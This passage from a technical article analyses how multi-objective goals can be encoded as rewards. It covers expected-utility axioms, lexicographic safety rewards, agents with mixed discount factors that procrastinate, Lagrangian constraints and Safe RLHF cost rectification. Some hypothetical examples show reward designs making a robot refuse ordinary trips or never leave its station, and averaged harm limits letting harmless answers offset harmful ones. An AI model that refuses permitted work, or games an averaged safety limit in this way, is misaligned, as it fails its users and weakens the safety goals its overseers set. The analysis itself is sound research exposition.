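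But adding information to the state doesn't let a single reward express a goal that violates independence. A policy's value is still an average over runs, so no single reward can rank the coin toss above both rushing and waiting.

Bowling and colleagues give an example that falls between these cases. An agent randomly receives 0 or 1, then chooses a second 0 or 1. If the goal is the total's average minus a large multiple of its variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They recommend including the earlier reward in the state, which allows a Markovian reward to make this policy optimal. But that reward doesn't reproduce the goal's whole ranking. If the penalty is four times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 4·0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. This violates independence, which requires the even chance to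 be better than a certain 0 because a certain 1 is.

The critics of adding therefore reject different premises:

| What the critic wants | Premise the critic drops | Can a richer state restore a single reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The highest minimum of the expected returns | Independence | No |
| The most thresholds reached by expected returns | Independence | No |
| The most deliveries, subject to enough care on average | Independence and continuity | No |
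| Absolute priority for care | Continuity | No |
| No ranking between some options | Completeness | No |
| The highest average of each run's minimum, or of a concave function of its total | Pareto indifference and temporal γ-indifference | Yes |

The answers in the last column concern the ranking of all policies. A policy that gives (5, 5) on every run has the same expected return in each component as a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), but someone who wants every run to be balanced prefers the constant policy. This is why Pareto indifference appears in the last row.

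Constrained goals violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the robot should maximise deliveries while keeping its expected care at 5 or more. Waiting is better than rushing because only waiting satisfies the constraint. If we mix each option half and half with waiting, waiting is still worth (0, 10), but rushing becomes the coin toss, worth (5, 5). The toss satisfies the constraint and delivers more than waiting, so the order reverses, which violates independence. Since waiting ranks between the toss and rushing, continuity requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as waiting. No such mixture exists, because the toss alone is better than waiting, and adding any amount of rushing breaks the constraint and makes it worse than waiting.

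### Rewards with more than one dimension

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel safely, leave it undelivered, or injure someone on the way. Continuity implies that, at some probability of injury, attempting the delivery is as good as leaving the parcel. With a reward of 2 for the delivery and a penalty of one million for an injury, that probability is about two in a million. A designer who wants the robot to refuse any risk of injury, however small, has to give up continuity.

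In a 1953 report, Melvin Hausner showed that a preference satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, still has an expected utility, though it may be a vector. These vectors are compared lexicographically, so a later component matters only when all earlier ones are tied.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to agents that act over many steps. It adds the assumption that past events don't affect preferences between futures, except that some events end the run and make the future irrelevant. The agent then receives a vector of rewards, and a triangular matrix replaces the discount factor. Because the matrix is triangular, the future value of a high-priority component can affect a lower-priority one, but not the reverse.

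Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many components are needed. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if continuity holds among the safe outcomes and there is one kind of unsafe outcome, which is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. An unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome with ordinary utility u has utility (0, u).

For example, suppose rewards are not discounted and the robot earns 3, then has a 10% chance of causing an injury and otherwise earns 2 more. The first component is −0.1, because the probability of injury is 0.1. The second is 0.9·(3 + 2) = 4.5, because an injury also cancels the 3 that the robot had already earned. A policy with a 9% chance of injury is better, regardless of how much it earns.

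The drawback of a lexicographic goal that ranks avoiding injury above making deliveries is that the robot should give up any number of deliveries to reduce the probability of injury by one in a billion. If leaving the charging station always adds a little risk, the robot should never leave. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals are appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

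Dropping only continuity keeps some useful properties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic decision process has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. A constrained process may need a randomized policy, and its best policy may depend on the starting state. However, their proof requires discounting in every component, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their two-component safety model, which doesn't discount the probability of safety.

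Miura (2022) compares single and multi-dimensional rewards without requiring a full ranking. As Skalse and Abate describe it, the goal is a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. A single reward expresses the goal if every acceptable policy is optimal and no unacceptable one is. A multi-dimensional reward with thresholds expresses it if every acceptable policy reaches all the thresholds and no unacceptable one does. Miura showed that multi-dimensional rewards can express strictly more goals.

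In the two-armed robot example, let r1 be 1 whenever the robot uses its left arm and r2 be 1 whenever it uses its right arm, with γ = 0.9. Using a different arm in each room gives values of about 5.26 and 4.74, in either order. Using the same arm in both rooms gives 10 and 0. A threshold of 4.7 on each component accepts both policies the designer wants and rejects the two that use only one arm. No single reward on the same states can separate the policies this way. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power always requires violating at least one of their axioms.

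### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They claimed that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021).

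By the linearity theorem, a single reward can express any weighted combination of the components' expected returns. If the states stay the same and only expected returns matter, it can express nothing else. Expressing attitudes to risk requires a richer state, and even then only attitudes that satisfy independence can be expressed. Trade-offs over time are a separate difficulty when the components have different discount factors.

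Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum restricts which solutions the agent can find. As the corridor example showed, this is true of deterministic policies, but it matters less if the agent may randomise and only expected returns count. They also infer from the limits of weighted sums that scalar rewards in general are limited. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports this inference for rankings, but not for optimal policies, as the reward for moderate driving shows.

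Their other main objection is that an agent with a single reward can't adapt quickly when its goal changes. An agent that receives the components separately can learn about policies for other goals while it pursues the current one. The theorems don't address this objection because they concern one fixed goal, but summing the components does lose information. An agent can avoid that loss by keeping the components separate and still act on their sum, as in Q-decomposition.

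Silver and colleagues also prefer a single reward because they regard it as the general problem, with multiple objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a vector of length one, so the vector formulation is more general. This is true by definition, but whether a particular goal needs the extra generality depends on which of the axioms it satisfies.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the relative weights of these drives aren't fixed, since an animal values food more when it is hungry. This is weaker evidence against a single reward than it seems, because a Markovian reward can depend on the state, which can include how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution selected for reproductive fitness alone and still produced animals with many drives, so an agent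 trained on a single reward might also develop several objectives internally. They think designing the objectives explicitly is more practical, and also safer because a single reward that covers everything is hard to write. Both claims are engineering judgements that the theorems neither prove nor disprove.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common unit. They also note that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. They want designers to know what a reward rules out and to consider other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards.

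Completeness allows indifference, so we need to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. We can do this by improving one option slightly. Suppose we can't rank policy A, worth (10, 4), against policy B, worth (7, 8), and A then improves to (10.1, 4). If A and B had been equally good, the improved A would be better than B. But someone who finds deliveries and care hard to compare may still be unable to rank the two policies, and no single reward can represent those preferences.

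A set of weights can leave two policies unranked. Suppose the designer is sure only that the weight on deliveries should be between 0.5 and 0.6, with the rest on care, and ranks one policy above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. B scores higher than A at 0.5 and A scores higher than B at 0.6, so they are unranked, both before and after A's small improvement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites work from 2013 and 2015 by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon on combining incomplete preferences of this kind, each represented by several utility functions. The robot still has to act when it faces such a choice, and if it has been trained on a single weighted sum, whoever set the weights has already made the choice.

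## What if the two components have different discount factors?

So far, deliveries and care have shared one discount factor, but a designer may want to discount them differently. Customers may lose interest in a late parcel within hours, while a broken vase next month is nearly as bad as a broken vase today. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* gives the example of computing, where the price of components falls at a rate unrelated to the interest rate on money, so a plan that involves both needs two discount factors. The components may also represent different people, such as a couple who share a household robot and aren't equally patient.

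If we discount each component at its own rate and then add, the objective is

E[ Σ (w1·γ1ᵗ·r1(t) + w2·γ2ᵗ·r2(t)) ]

Adding the rewards first leaves a single stream with a single discount factor, which is a different objective. If γ is 0.5 for deliveries and 0.9 for care, the robot's run (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3) is still worth 5.33, because its only delivery reward comes at step 0. The swapped run (0, 2), (1, 0), (3, 0) is worth 2 for care and 0.5·1 + 0.25·3 = 1.25 for deliveries, or 3.25 in total. Both runs have the summed stream 2, 1, 3, so any discounting of that stream gives them the same score.

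### An agent that always plans to work tomorrow

Keeping the discount factors separate also causes a problem. Silviu Pitis illustrates it in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. There is only one state, so today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 in the play component, which has γ = 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly in the present. Working gives a reward of 0.3 in the work component, which has γ = 0.9.

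| Plan | Play component | Work component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 0.9·3 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.81·3 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is the best of all possible plans, not just of these four. Seen from today (day 0), playing on day t adds 0.5·0.5ᵗ to the total and working adds 0.3·0.9ᵗ. Playing adds more today (0.5 versus 0.3), but working adds more tomorrow (0.27 versus 0.25) and on every later day.

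So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But if it makes a new plan tomorrow, it will count delays from that day, and play will again win by 0.5 to 0.3. The agent postpones work every day and ends up always playing, which is worth 1.00, the lowest total in the table. (One can do even worse. Working today and playing ever after is worth 0.8.)

Several obvious remedies fail. If the designer adds the rewards first, the agent gets 0.5 for playing and 0.3 for working, so it plays forever under any shared discount factor. Lowering the weight on play can make it work every day, but then it misses the day of play that would have raised the total to 3.20. Letting the shared factor vary doesn't help either. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) develops learning algorithms for a single reward whose discount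 rate changes over time and between transitions, but any such rate applied to the summed reward would multiply the 0.5 and the 0.3 by the same number on a given day.

Q-decomposition with a separate discount factor for each learner can switch to a worse policy and stay there. Suppose the agent currently always works. The learners' Q-values add up to 3.00 for working and to 0.5 + 0.9·3 = 3.20 for playing today, so the arbiter switches to play. Because there is only one state, the agent then plays every day, and the value falls from 3.00 to 1.00. It doesn't switch back, because working for one day would score only 0.3 + 0.5·1 = 0.8.

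With a single discount factor, switching to the action with the highest Q-value in each state never makes a policy worse, and many algorithms rely on this guarantee. The guarantee fails in *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022), which values one reward by a weighted sum of several discount functions. Jarboui and Akakzia warn that their algorithm for finding a policy that doesn't change over time can get stuck in a loop of suboptimal policies.

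The agent could also anticipate its later choices. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study an agent with one reward and a discount factor that changes over time. They treat each time step as a separate player who knows what the later players will do, and look for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its choice. An equilibrium always exists, but deciding whether one begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the work-and-play example, the equilibrium is easy to find but doesn't help, because each player gains 0.2 by playing and can't influence the later players, so they all play.

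### Why no fixed weights can work

Perhaps a better rule for combining the components would avoid the trouble. Pitis proves that there isn't one, if the combined preference has to meet four requirements:

- **Expected utility.** It satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them today as it will rank what remains of them tomorrow.
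- **Pareto indifference.** If every component is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- **Technical conditions.** The rule works whatever preferences the components have, and every component can make a difference to the result.

Each component also has to satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency on its own. The procrastinating agent violates only dynamic consistency. Today it prefers working tomorrow to playing tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, it prefers to play.

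The proof uses two earlier results. A preference that satisfies expected utility and dynamic consistency has a Bellman equation. If expected utility and Pareto indifference hold, the combined value is a weighted sum of the component values, plus a constant (Harsanyi's theorem). The technical conditions rule out weights of zero.

We now fix a state and a first action, and compare two plans, X and L, for what to do afterwards. Let d1 be X's lead over L in component 1, measured from the next step, and let d2 be its lead in component 2, measured the same way. We can calculate X's lead in the combined value, measured from the current step, in two ways.

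1. Take the weighted sum first, then apply each component's Bellman equation. The rewards for the first action are the same under both plans and cancel, which leaves w1·γ1·d1 + w2·γ2·d2.
2. Apply the combined preference's own Bellman equation first, with its own discount factor g, then take the weighted sum. This gives g·(w1·d1 + w2·d2).

Both are correct, so they must be equal:

w1·γ1·d1 + w2·γ2·d2 = w1·g·d1 + w2·g·d2

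If some plan X has d1 = 0 but d2 ≠ 0, the equation reduces to w2·γ2 = w2·g, so γ2 = g. Similarly, a plan with d2 = 0 but d1 ≠ 0 gives γ1 = g. All three discount factors are then equal, which contradicts the assumption that the components can have any preferences, including any discount factors.

Mixing two plans produces the X we need. Suppose plan M beats plan L by 2 in component 1 and loses to it by 1 in component 2, while plan N loses to L by 1 in component 1 and beats it by 1 in component 2. Following M with probability 1/3 and N otherwise gives d1 = 0 and d2 = 1/3. Following each with probability 1/2 gives d1 = 1/2 and d2 = 0.

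The proof also shows when two different discount factors are harmless. If the agent's actions never affect component 1, then d1 is always 0 and the proof implies only that γ2 = g. Different discount factors cause problems when the agent can trade one component against the other.

### The same conflict in groups of people

Economists had already found a similar conflict among people who must share one stream of consumption. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, if the members of a group differ at all in their time preferences, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Collective Time Preferences*, they conclude that a single decision maker who embodies several "personalities" must also be time-inconsistent. The agent with separate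 rewards for work and play is a decision maker of this kind.

Adding the members' utilities also produces a kind of inconsistency, a bias towards the present. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.5 and Bob 0.9, and they enjoy everything equally. On average, they value a reward t days away at (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2 of its face value, which is 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow and 0.53 the day after. Waiting from today until tomorrow therefore reduces the reward's value by 30%. Waiting from day 10 until day 11 reduces it by only about 10%, because Alice gives both days almost no weight, so the reduction depends almost entirely on Bob's discount factor. The couple prefer 10 today to 13 tomorrow, but 13 on day 11 to 10 on day 10. When day 10 comes, they will reverse the second preference and take the 10.

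Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose on behalf of groups. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up utilities. This suggests that the conflict affects real choices, but it doesn't show which way of choosing is right.

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Time consistency requires a plan that is best today to remain best on later dates. Time invariance requires preferences to stay the same when all dates shift by the same amount. The two can't be told apart for one person with a constant discount factor, but they have very different consequences for a group. The procrastinating agent's preferences are time-invariant. It weighs work and play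 the same way every morning, so it never works. An agent could instead give up time invariance and remain consistent.

*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, also recommends representing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one.

### Letting the weights change

In the impossibility proof, the second calculation used the same weights tomorrow as today. Suppose tomorrow's weights can be different, and call them w1′ and w2′. The same argument then gives

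w1·γ1 = g·w1′ and w2·γ2 = g·w2′

so each new weight is the old one times γi/g. Dividing by g rescales both weights equally, so the change in their ratio comes entirely from the components' own discount factors. Pitis proves that if the weights change in this way after every step, the combined preference satisfies all four requirements. The price is that the weights now depend on what has happened so far.

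Here is the example again, starting from equal weights and with g = 0.9:

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Weighted reward for playing | Weighted reward for working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.3 | Play |
| 1 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.3 | Work |
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.3 | Work |

The weight on play keeps falling, so the agent no longer has a reason to change its plan. It works from day 1 onwards and gets the planned total of 0.5 + 0.9·3 = 3.20.

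To train such an agent with ordinary algorithms, the designer adds one number per component to the state. Each number yi starts at 1, and after every step the agent multiplies it by γi/g, where g is the discount factor for the combined reward. The combined reward for a step is w1·y1·r1 + w2·y2·r2, which is Markovian on the enlarged state. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

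When the discount factors are constant, yi is (γi/g)ᵗ, so the agent only needs to know how many steps have passed. This was known well before Pitis. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains the construction for any number of components. It adds the time step to the state, uses the largest discount factor for the whole problem and multiplies each component's reward at step t by (γi/γmax)ᵗ. These multipliers equal Pitis's yi when g = γmax. Pitis's version is more general because it allows discount factors that depend on the state and action. Two runs of the same length can then lead to different weights, so the agent needs to know more than the number of steps.

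### The most patient component takes over

In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out what the best policies look like for an agent that maximises a sum of discounted returns with different discount factors. A stationary policy, which ignores the time step, can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount, even if it is allowed to randomise. In the example, a policy that plays with probability p every day is worth p·1 + (1 − p)·3, so no stationary policy is worth more than 3.00, and the shortfall is at least 0.20.

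With finitely many states and actions, though, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time step, doesn't randomise, and becomes stationary after finitely many steps. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends this to problems with constraints, where the agent may have to randomise before its policy becomes stationary.

According to Carmon, after some step, every action of an optimal policy must also be optimal for the component with the largest discount factor, considered alone. From then on, the other components matter only when several actions are optimal for that component, and the component with the next largest discount factor breaks the tie.

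He also gives a formula for a step by which this must have happened. With two components, that step is the first t at which (γ2/γ1)ᵗ times the range of values in the less patient component is smaller than the smallest mistake in the more patient one. In the work-and-play example, the smallest mistake is to play for one day, which lowers the work component's value by 0.3. The play component's values range from 0 to 1. Since (0.5/0.9)² is about 0.31 and (0.5/0.9)³ is about 0.17, the product first falls below 0.3 on day 3. The agent starts working on day 1, before this upper limit.

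To compute the whole policy, one can find the stationary part first and then work backwards through the earlier steps.

This takeover may not be what the designer wants. Suppose the delivery robot discounts care at 0.99 and deliveries at 0.9. After 50 steps, the weight on deliveries relative to care has fallen to (0.9/0.99)⁵⁰ of its initial value, which is less than 1%. A second robot that starts in the same building at that moment gives deliveries their full weight. The parcels are equally urgent for both robots, but the first is still following the priorities it had at step 0.

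### Who decides for the later steps?

Pitis discusses this drawback. Dynamic consistency lets the preferences at the first step override all later ones, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. This is useful if the later preferences are temptations, as in the example, but less useful if they reflect something the agent or its users have learned.

Treating each step as a separate generation and giving every generation a positive weight doesn't fully solve the problem. If the weights have a finite total, some finite number of early generations must hold almost all of it. With bounded utilities, the preferences of those generations can outweigh those of all later generations combined.

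Another option is to treat all steps alike and choose the stationary policy with the highest average value over time. In the example, the agent then works every day, and each day's value is 3.00. Playing on day 0 would raise that day's value to 3.20 without lowering any later day's value, since each value counts only rewards from that day onward. Working every day therefore violates the Pareto principle. But the same argument applies to every day, and an agent that always followed it would always play. Pitis cites earlier results that no rule can both satisfy the Pareto principle and treat all generations equally.

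He proposes two compromises. One is to let each planner control only N steps and then reset the weights. The first planner loses little because it gives distant days little weight. Playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 to it, which is more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. But under this scheme the agent plays every N days, whether or not that is desirable.

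The other compromise, historical discounting, phases out old preferences gradually. After each step, the number for component i becomes

η·(yi·γi/g) + (1 − η)·wi

where wi is the weight that a new planner would choose on that day and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first planner keeps full control. With η = 0, every day starts afresh, as it does for the procrastinating agent.

Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which preferences actually change. Over the first ten days, a preference for occasional play gradually replaces the original play component. This new preference has γ = 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for playing, but only after a stretch of days without play. The right-hand column shows the total value under the first day's preferences.

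| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
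| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.95, the first planner gets almost 99% of the highest value it could get, and the agent still moves to the new preference after 24 days. At η = 1, the agent never moves to it. These figures come from one small calculated example with an invented change of preferences, so they illustrate the compromise but don't show how well it would work in a trained agent.

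The exact repair also leaves the discount factor g open. Its value doesn't affect which plan is best from the start, because the discounted weight on component i at step t is gᵗ·(γi/g)ᵗ = γiᵗ for any g. It does affect how the agent compares situations it could reach by different histories. Pitis suggests several ways to set g, such as using the largest component factor or choosing g at each step so that the weights keep adding up to 1. For Alice and Bob, the second method gives 0.70 at the first step and 0.76 at the next, and approaches Bob's 0.9 over time. Pitis regards the choice as a normative question and leaves it unanswered.

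Economists don't agree on how to combine discount rates either. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes three rules that Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed in 2018. The first adds up the group members' discounted utilities, another uses the most pessimistic weights, and the third uses the most pessimistic discount function.

With historical discounting, g can change what the agent does because it determines how large the inherited weights are compared with the new ones. In the original example, with unchanging preferences and η = 0.62, if g is 0.9, the weight on play falls below the critical level of 0.6 on day 3, so the agent plays three times and then always works. If g is 0.99, the weight on work shrinks as well, so the ratio between the two never falls below 0.6 and the agent plays forever.

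## How can a gain in one component be stopped from paying for a loss in the other?

Under a weighted sum, one extra unit of deliveries always offsets the loss of w1/w2 units of care, whether the robot has been careful all day or has just broken its third vase. A large enough gain in deliveries therefore makes up for any loss of care. Sometimes the designer wants this, as when Krakovna and colleagues' agent breaks eggs to make an omelette. It is a problem if the designer thinks no number of deliveries would justify the harm, or would require more deliveries for each further unit of care lost as the harm grows.

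### What a fixed penalty deters

Suppose the robot's reward is r1 − λ·h, where h is the amount of harm it does and λ is the penalty per unit of harm. This is a weighted sum whose second component is −h. If λ is 20 and a shortcut through a shop display causes 1 unit of harm, the penalty for taking the shortcut is 20.

- If the shortcut gains 10, it scores 10 − 20 = −10, and the robot goes around.
- If the shortcut gains 100, it scores 100 − 20 = 80, and the robot goes through.

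If the designer raises λ to 200, the robot will still take a shortcut worth 250. A higher λ can also make the robot refuse ordinary trips that carry a small risk. A trip worth 4 with a 5% chance of causing the same harm scores 4 − 0.05·20 = 3 when λ is 20, but 4 − 0.05·200 = −6 when λ is 200, so the robot stays at its station. The robot makes this trip only if λ is below 80 and refuses the shortcut worth 100 only if λ is above 100, so no fixed penalty does both.

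### Units and frequency are hidden weights

The effect of the weights depends on the units of the components, even when both weights are 1. If the designer measures damage in cents instead of euros, a broken glass counts as 500 instead of 5, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a low-priority task with large enough rewards can dominate a high-priority one when the rewards are summed.

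The balance between components also depends on how often each one gives a reward. Suppose a robot receives a delivery reward of 10 once and a care reward of 0.1 for each step without a collision. Over a collision-free trip of 100 steps, each component totals 10 without discounting. If engineers then make the robot decide twice as often, the same trip takes 200 steps and the care rewards total 20, which doubles their weight even though no reward value has changed. Discounting also shifts the balance. With γ = 0.99 and the original 100 steps, the care rewards are worth 6.3 at the start of the trip, while the delivery reward, which comes at the end, is worth only 3.7.

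### Adjusting the weight until a constraint holds

A designer who can't put a price on care may still be able to set a minimum. The task is then to maximise the value of deliveries, V1, while keeping the value of care, V2, at c or more. The Lagrangian method turns this into a sum with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

V1 + λ·(V2 − c)

Since λ·c is the same for every policy, the agent can train on the ordinary summed reward r1 + λ·r2. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the weight:

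λ ← max(0, λ + η·(c − V2))

Here η is a small step size. λ rises when the robot is too careless and falls when it is more careful than necessary. If a shortcut starts to earn more reward, λ keeps rising until taking the shortcut no longer increases the combined reward.

The best policy under the constraint also maximises the sum for the right λ. If the robot may randomise, the achievable value vectors form a convex shape, so we can draw a straight line that touches the shape at the constrained optimum, with no achievable point beyond it. The slope of that line gives λ. In the corridor, where rushing is worth (10, 0) and waiting (0, 10), the best policy with care of at least 5 is the coin toss, worth (5, 5). The right λ is 1, and the toss then scores 10, the maximum.

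But rushing also scores 10 and has no care. An agent that trains on the sum may therefore learn a policy that violates the constraint, even with exactly the right weight.

The multiplier may not settle either. Suppose λ is 0.98 and η is 0.01. The robot rushes, its care falls short of the minimum by 5, and λ rises to 1.03. Now the robot waits, its care exceeds the minimum by 5, and λ falls back to 0.98. Training alternates between the two policies indefinitely. The robot's values average (5, 5) over the rounds, but its policy when training stops is either rushing or waiting. Ruling out randomisation doesn't help, because no λ selects moderate driving, worth (4, 4), even when it is the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint, as it is with a minimum of 4.

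Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a constrained problem in which no linear combination of the rewards can induce the optimal policy. They instead make the multiplier λ part of the agent's state and keep updating it while the agent runs, and they prove that this procedure samples its actions from the optimal policy. The corridor robot's policy would then be to alternate, rushing when λ is below 1 and waiting when it is above 1. However, the robot has to keep measuring its care after training to update λ.

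### When careful runs pay for careless ones

A constraint on average care limits how much care the robot can give up for deliveries, but it still lets careful runs offset careless ones. The coin toss satisfies the constraint even though the robot takes no care on half of its runs.

The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models by rewarding answers according to a model of people's judgements. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 method by Dai and others, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the method as maximising expected helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm.

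Suppose harmful answers have positive costs, harmless ones have negative costs, and the limit on the average is 0. If nine answers cost −1 each and a tenth costs 9, the average is 0 and the constraint holds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a harmless answer earns no credit. The order of the two operations matters:

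| Quantity that must not exceed 0 | Value for the ten answers | Constraint satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost | 0 | Yes |
| The average cost, or 0 if that is higher | 0 | Yes |
| The average of each answer's cost, or 0 if that is higher | 0.9 | No |

In the 2024 paper's comparison, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with the ordinary average, compared with only a few with the rectified costs. The difference is large, but it comes from a single comparison by the new method's developers. The stricter rule also has a drawback. Since no answer can now have a negative cost, the update rule above can raise λ but never lower it. If the harm model wrongly flags some harmless answers, training will push the language model harder and harder to avoid them.

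*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) puts the maximum outside the average, as in the table's second row, and uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. It argues that Lagrangian methods give guarantees only for an average of the policies from training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't feasible. Its own theorem limits the violation to a small amount ε, but this limit applies to the average cost, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. The paper rejects a limit on every answer as brittle, because training would then depend on the single worst violation.

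*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* raises a different objection, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. The paper uses a statistical framework that provides such a guarantee. This addresses the risk that the model exceeds the limit, but an acceptable average can still include some very harmful answers.

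### Concave transforms

Another option is to transform each component before adding:

f(r1, r2) = g(r1) + g(r2)

where g is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. Further gains in a component that is already high then count for little, and losses in a low one count for a lot. If g is the logarithm, halving care costs the same as halving deliveries, whatever their levels.

The logarithm makes it harder to offset a loss in one component with a gain in the other, but doesn't rule it out. Policy B, with values (7, 8), scores log 56, and a policy with values (100, 1) beats it with log 100. g must have an upper bound to limit how large a loss a gain in the other component can offset.

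Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform with a ceiling for language models. Their reward models are fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. If one answer's score is x points higher than another's, the model predicts that people will prefer it with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, they pick a reference answer that is good enough, and use

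u = log σ(score − reference score)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. This assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements of the two properties are independent.

Wang and colleagues compare a balanced answer with a lopsided one:

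| | Balanced answer | Lopsided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the first reference | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Probability of beating the second reference | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of beating both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The two answers have the same raw sum, so training on it doesn't change their relative likelihood. Training on the transformed sum at a standard strength multiplies the likelihood of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by 1.8. The transform also reduces the extra reward for improving answers that are already very good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the likelihood of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

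Each property's score cannot exceed 0, because no probability exceeds 1. An answer with an even chance of beating the helpfulness reference scores −0.69 on helpfulness, so it can gain at most 0.69 by becoming more helpful. That gain can offset a fall in its chance of beating the harmlessness reference from a half to a quarter, but no further.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum clearly outperformed the best of nine weighted sums. It also did so when the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and instead drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and picked the one with the highest combined score. This suggests that the benefit didn't come only from the rule's effect on training.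 But the test measured success on both properties at once, which the transform was designed to achieve.

With the transform, the designer still has to weight the components, by choosing their reference scores. If the reference for helpfulness is low, most answers are already near the ceiling for helpfulness, so training concentrates on harmlessness. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, and they say that their choices are probably not optimal. When they trained for helpfulness alone with a fixed reference of zero for every prompt, the transform did worse than the raw reward.

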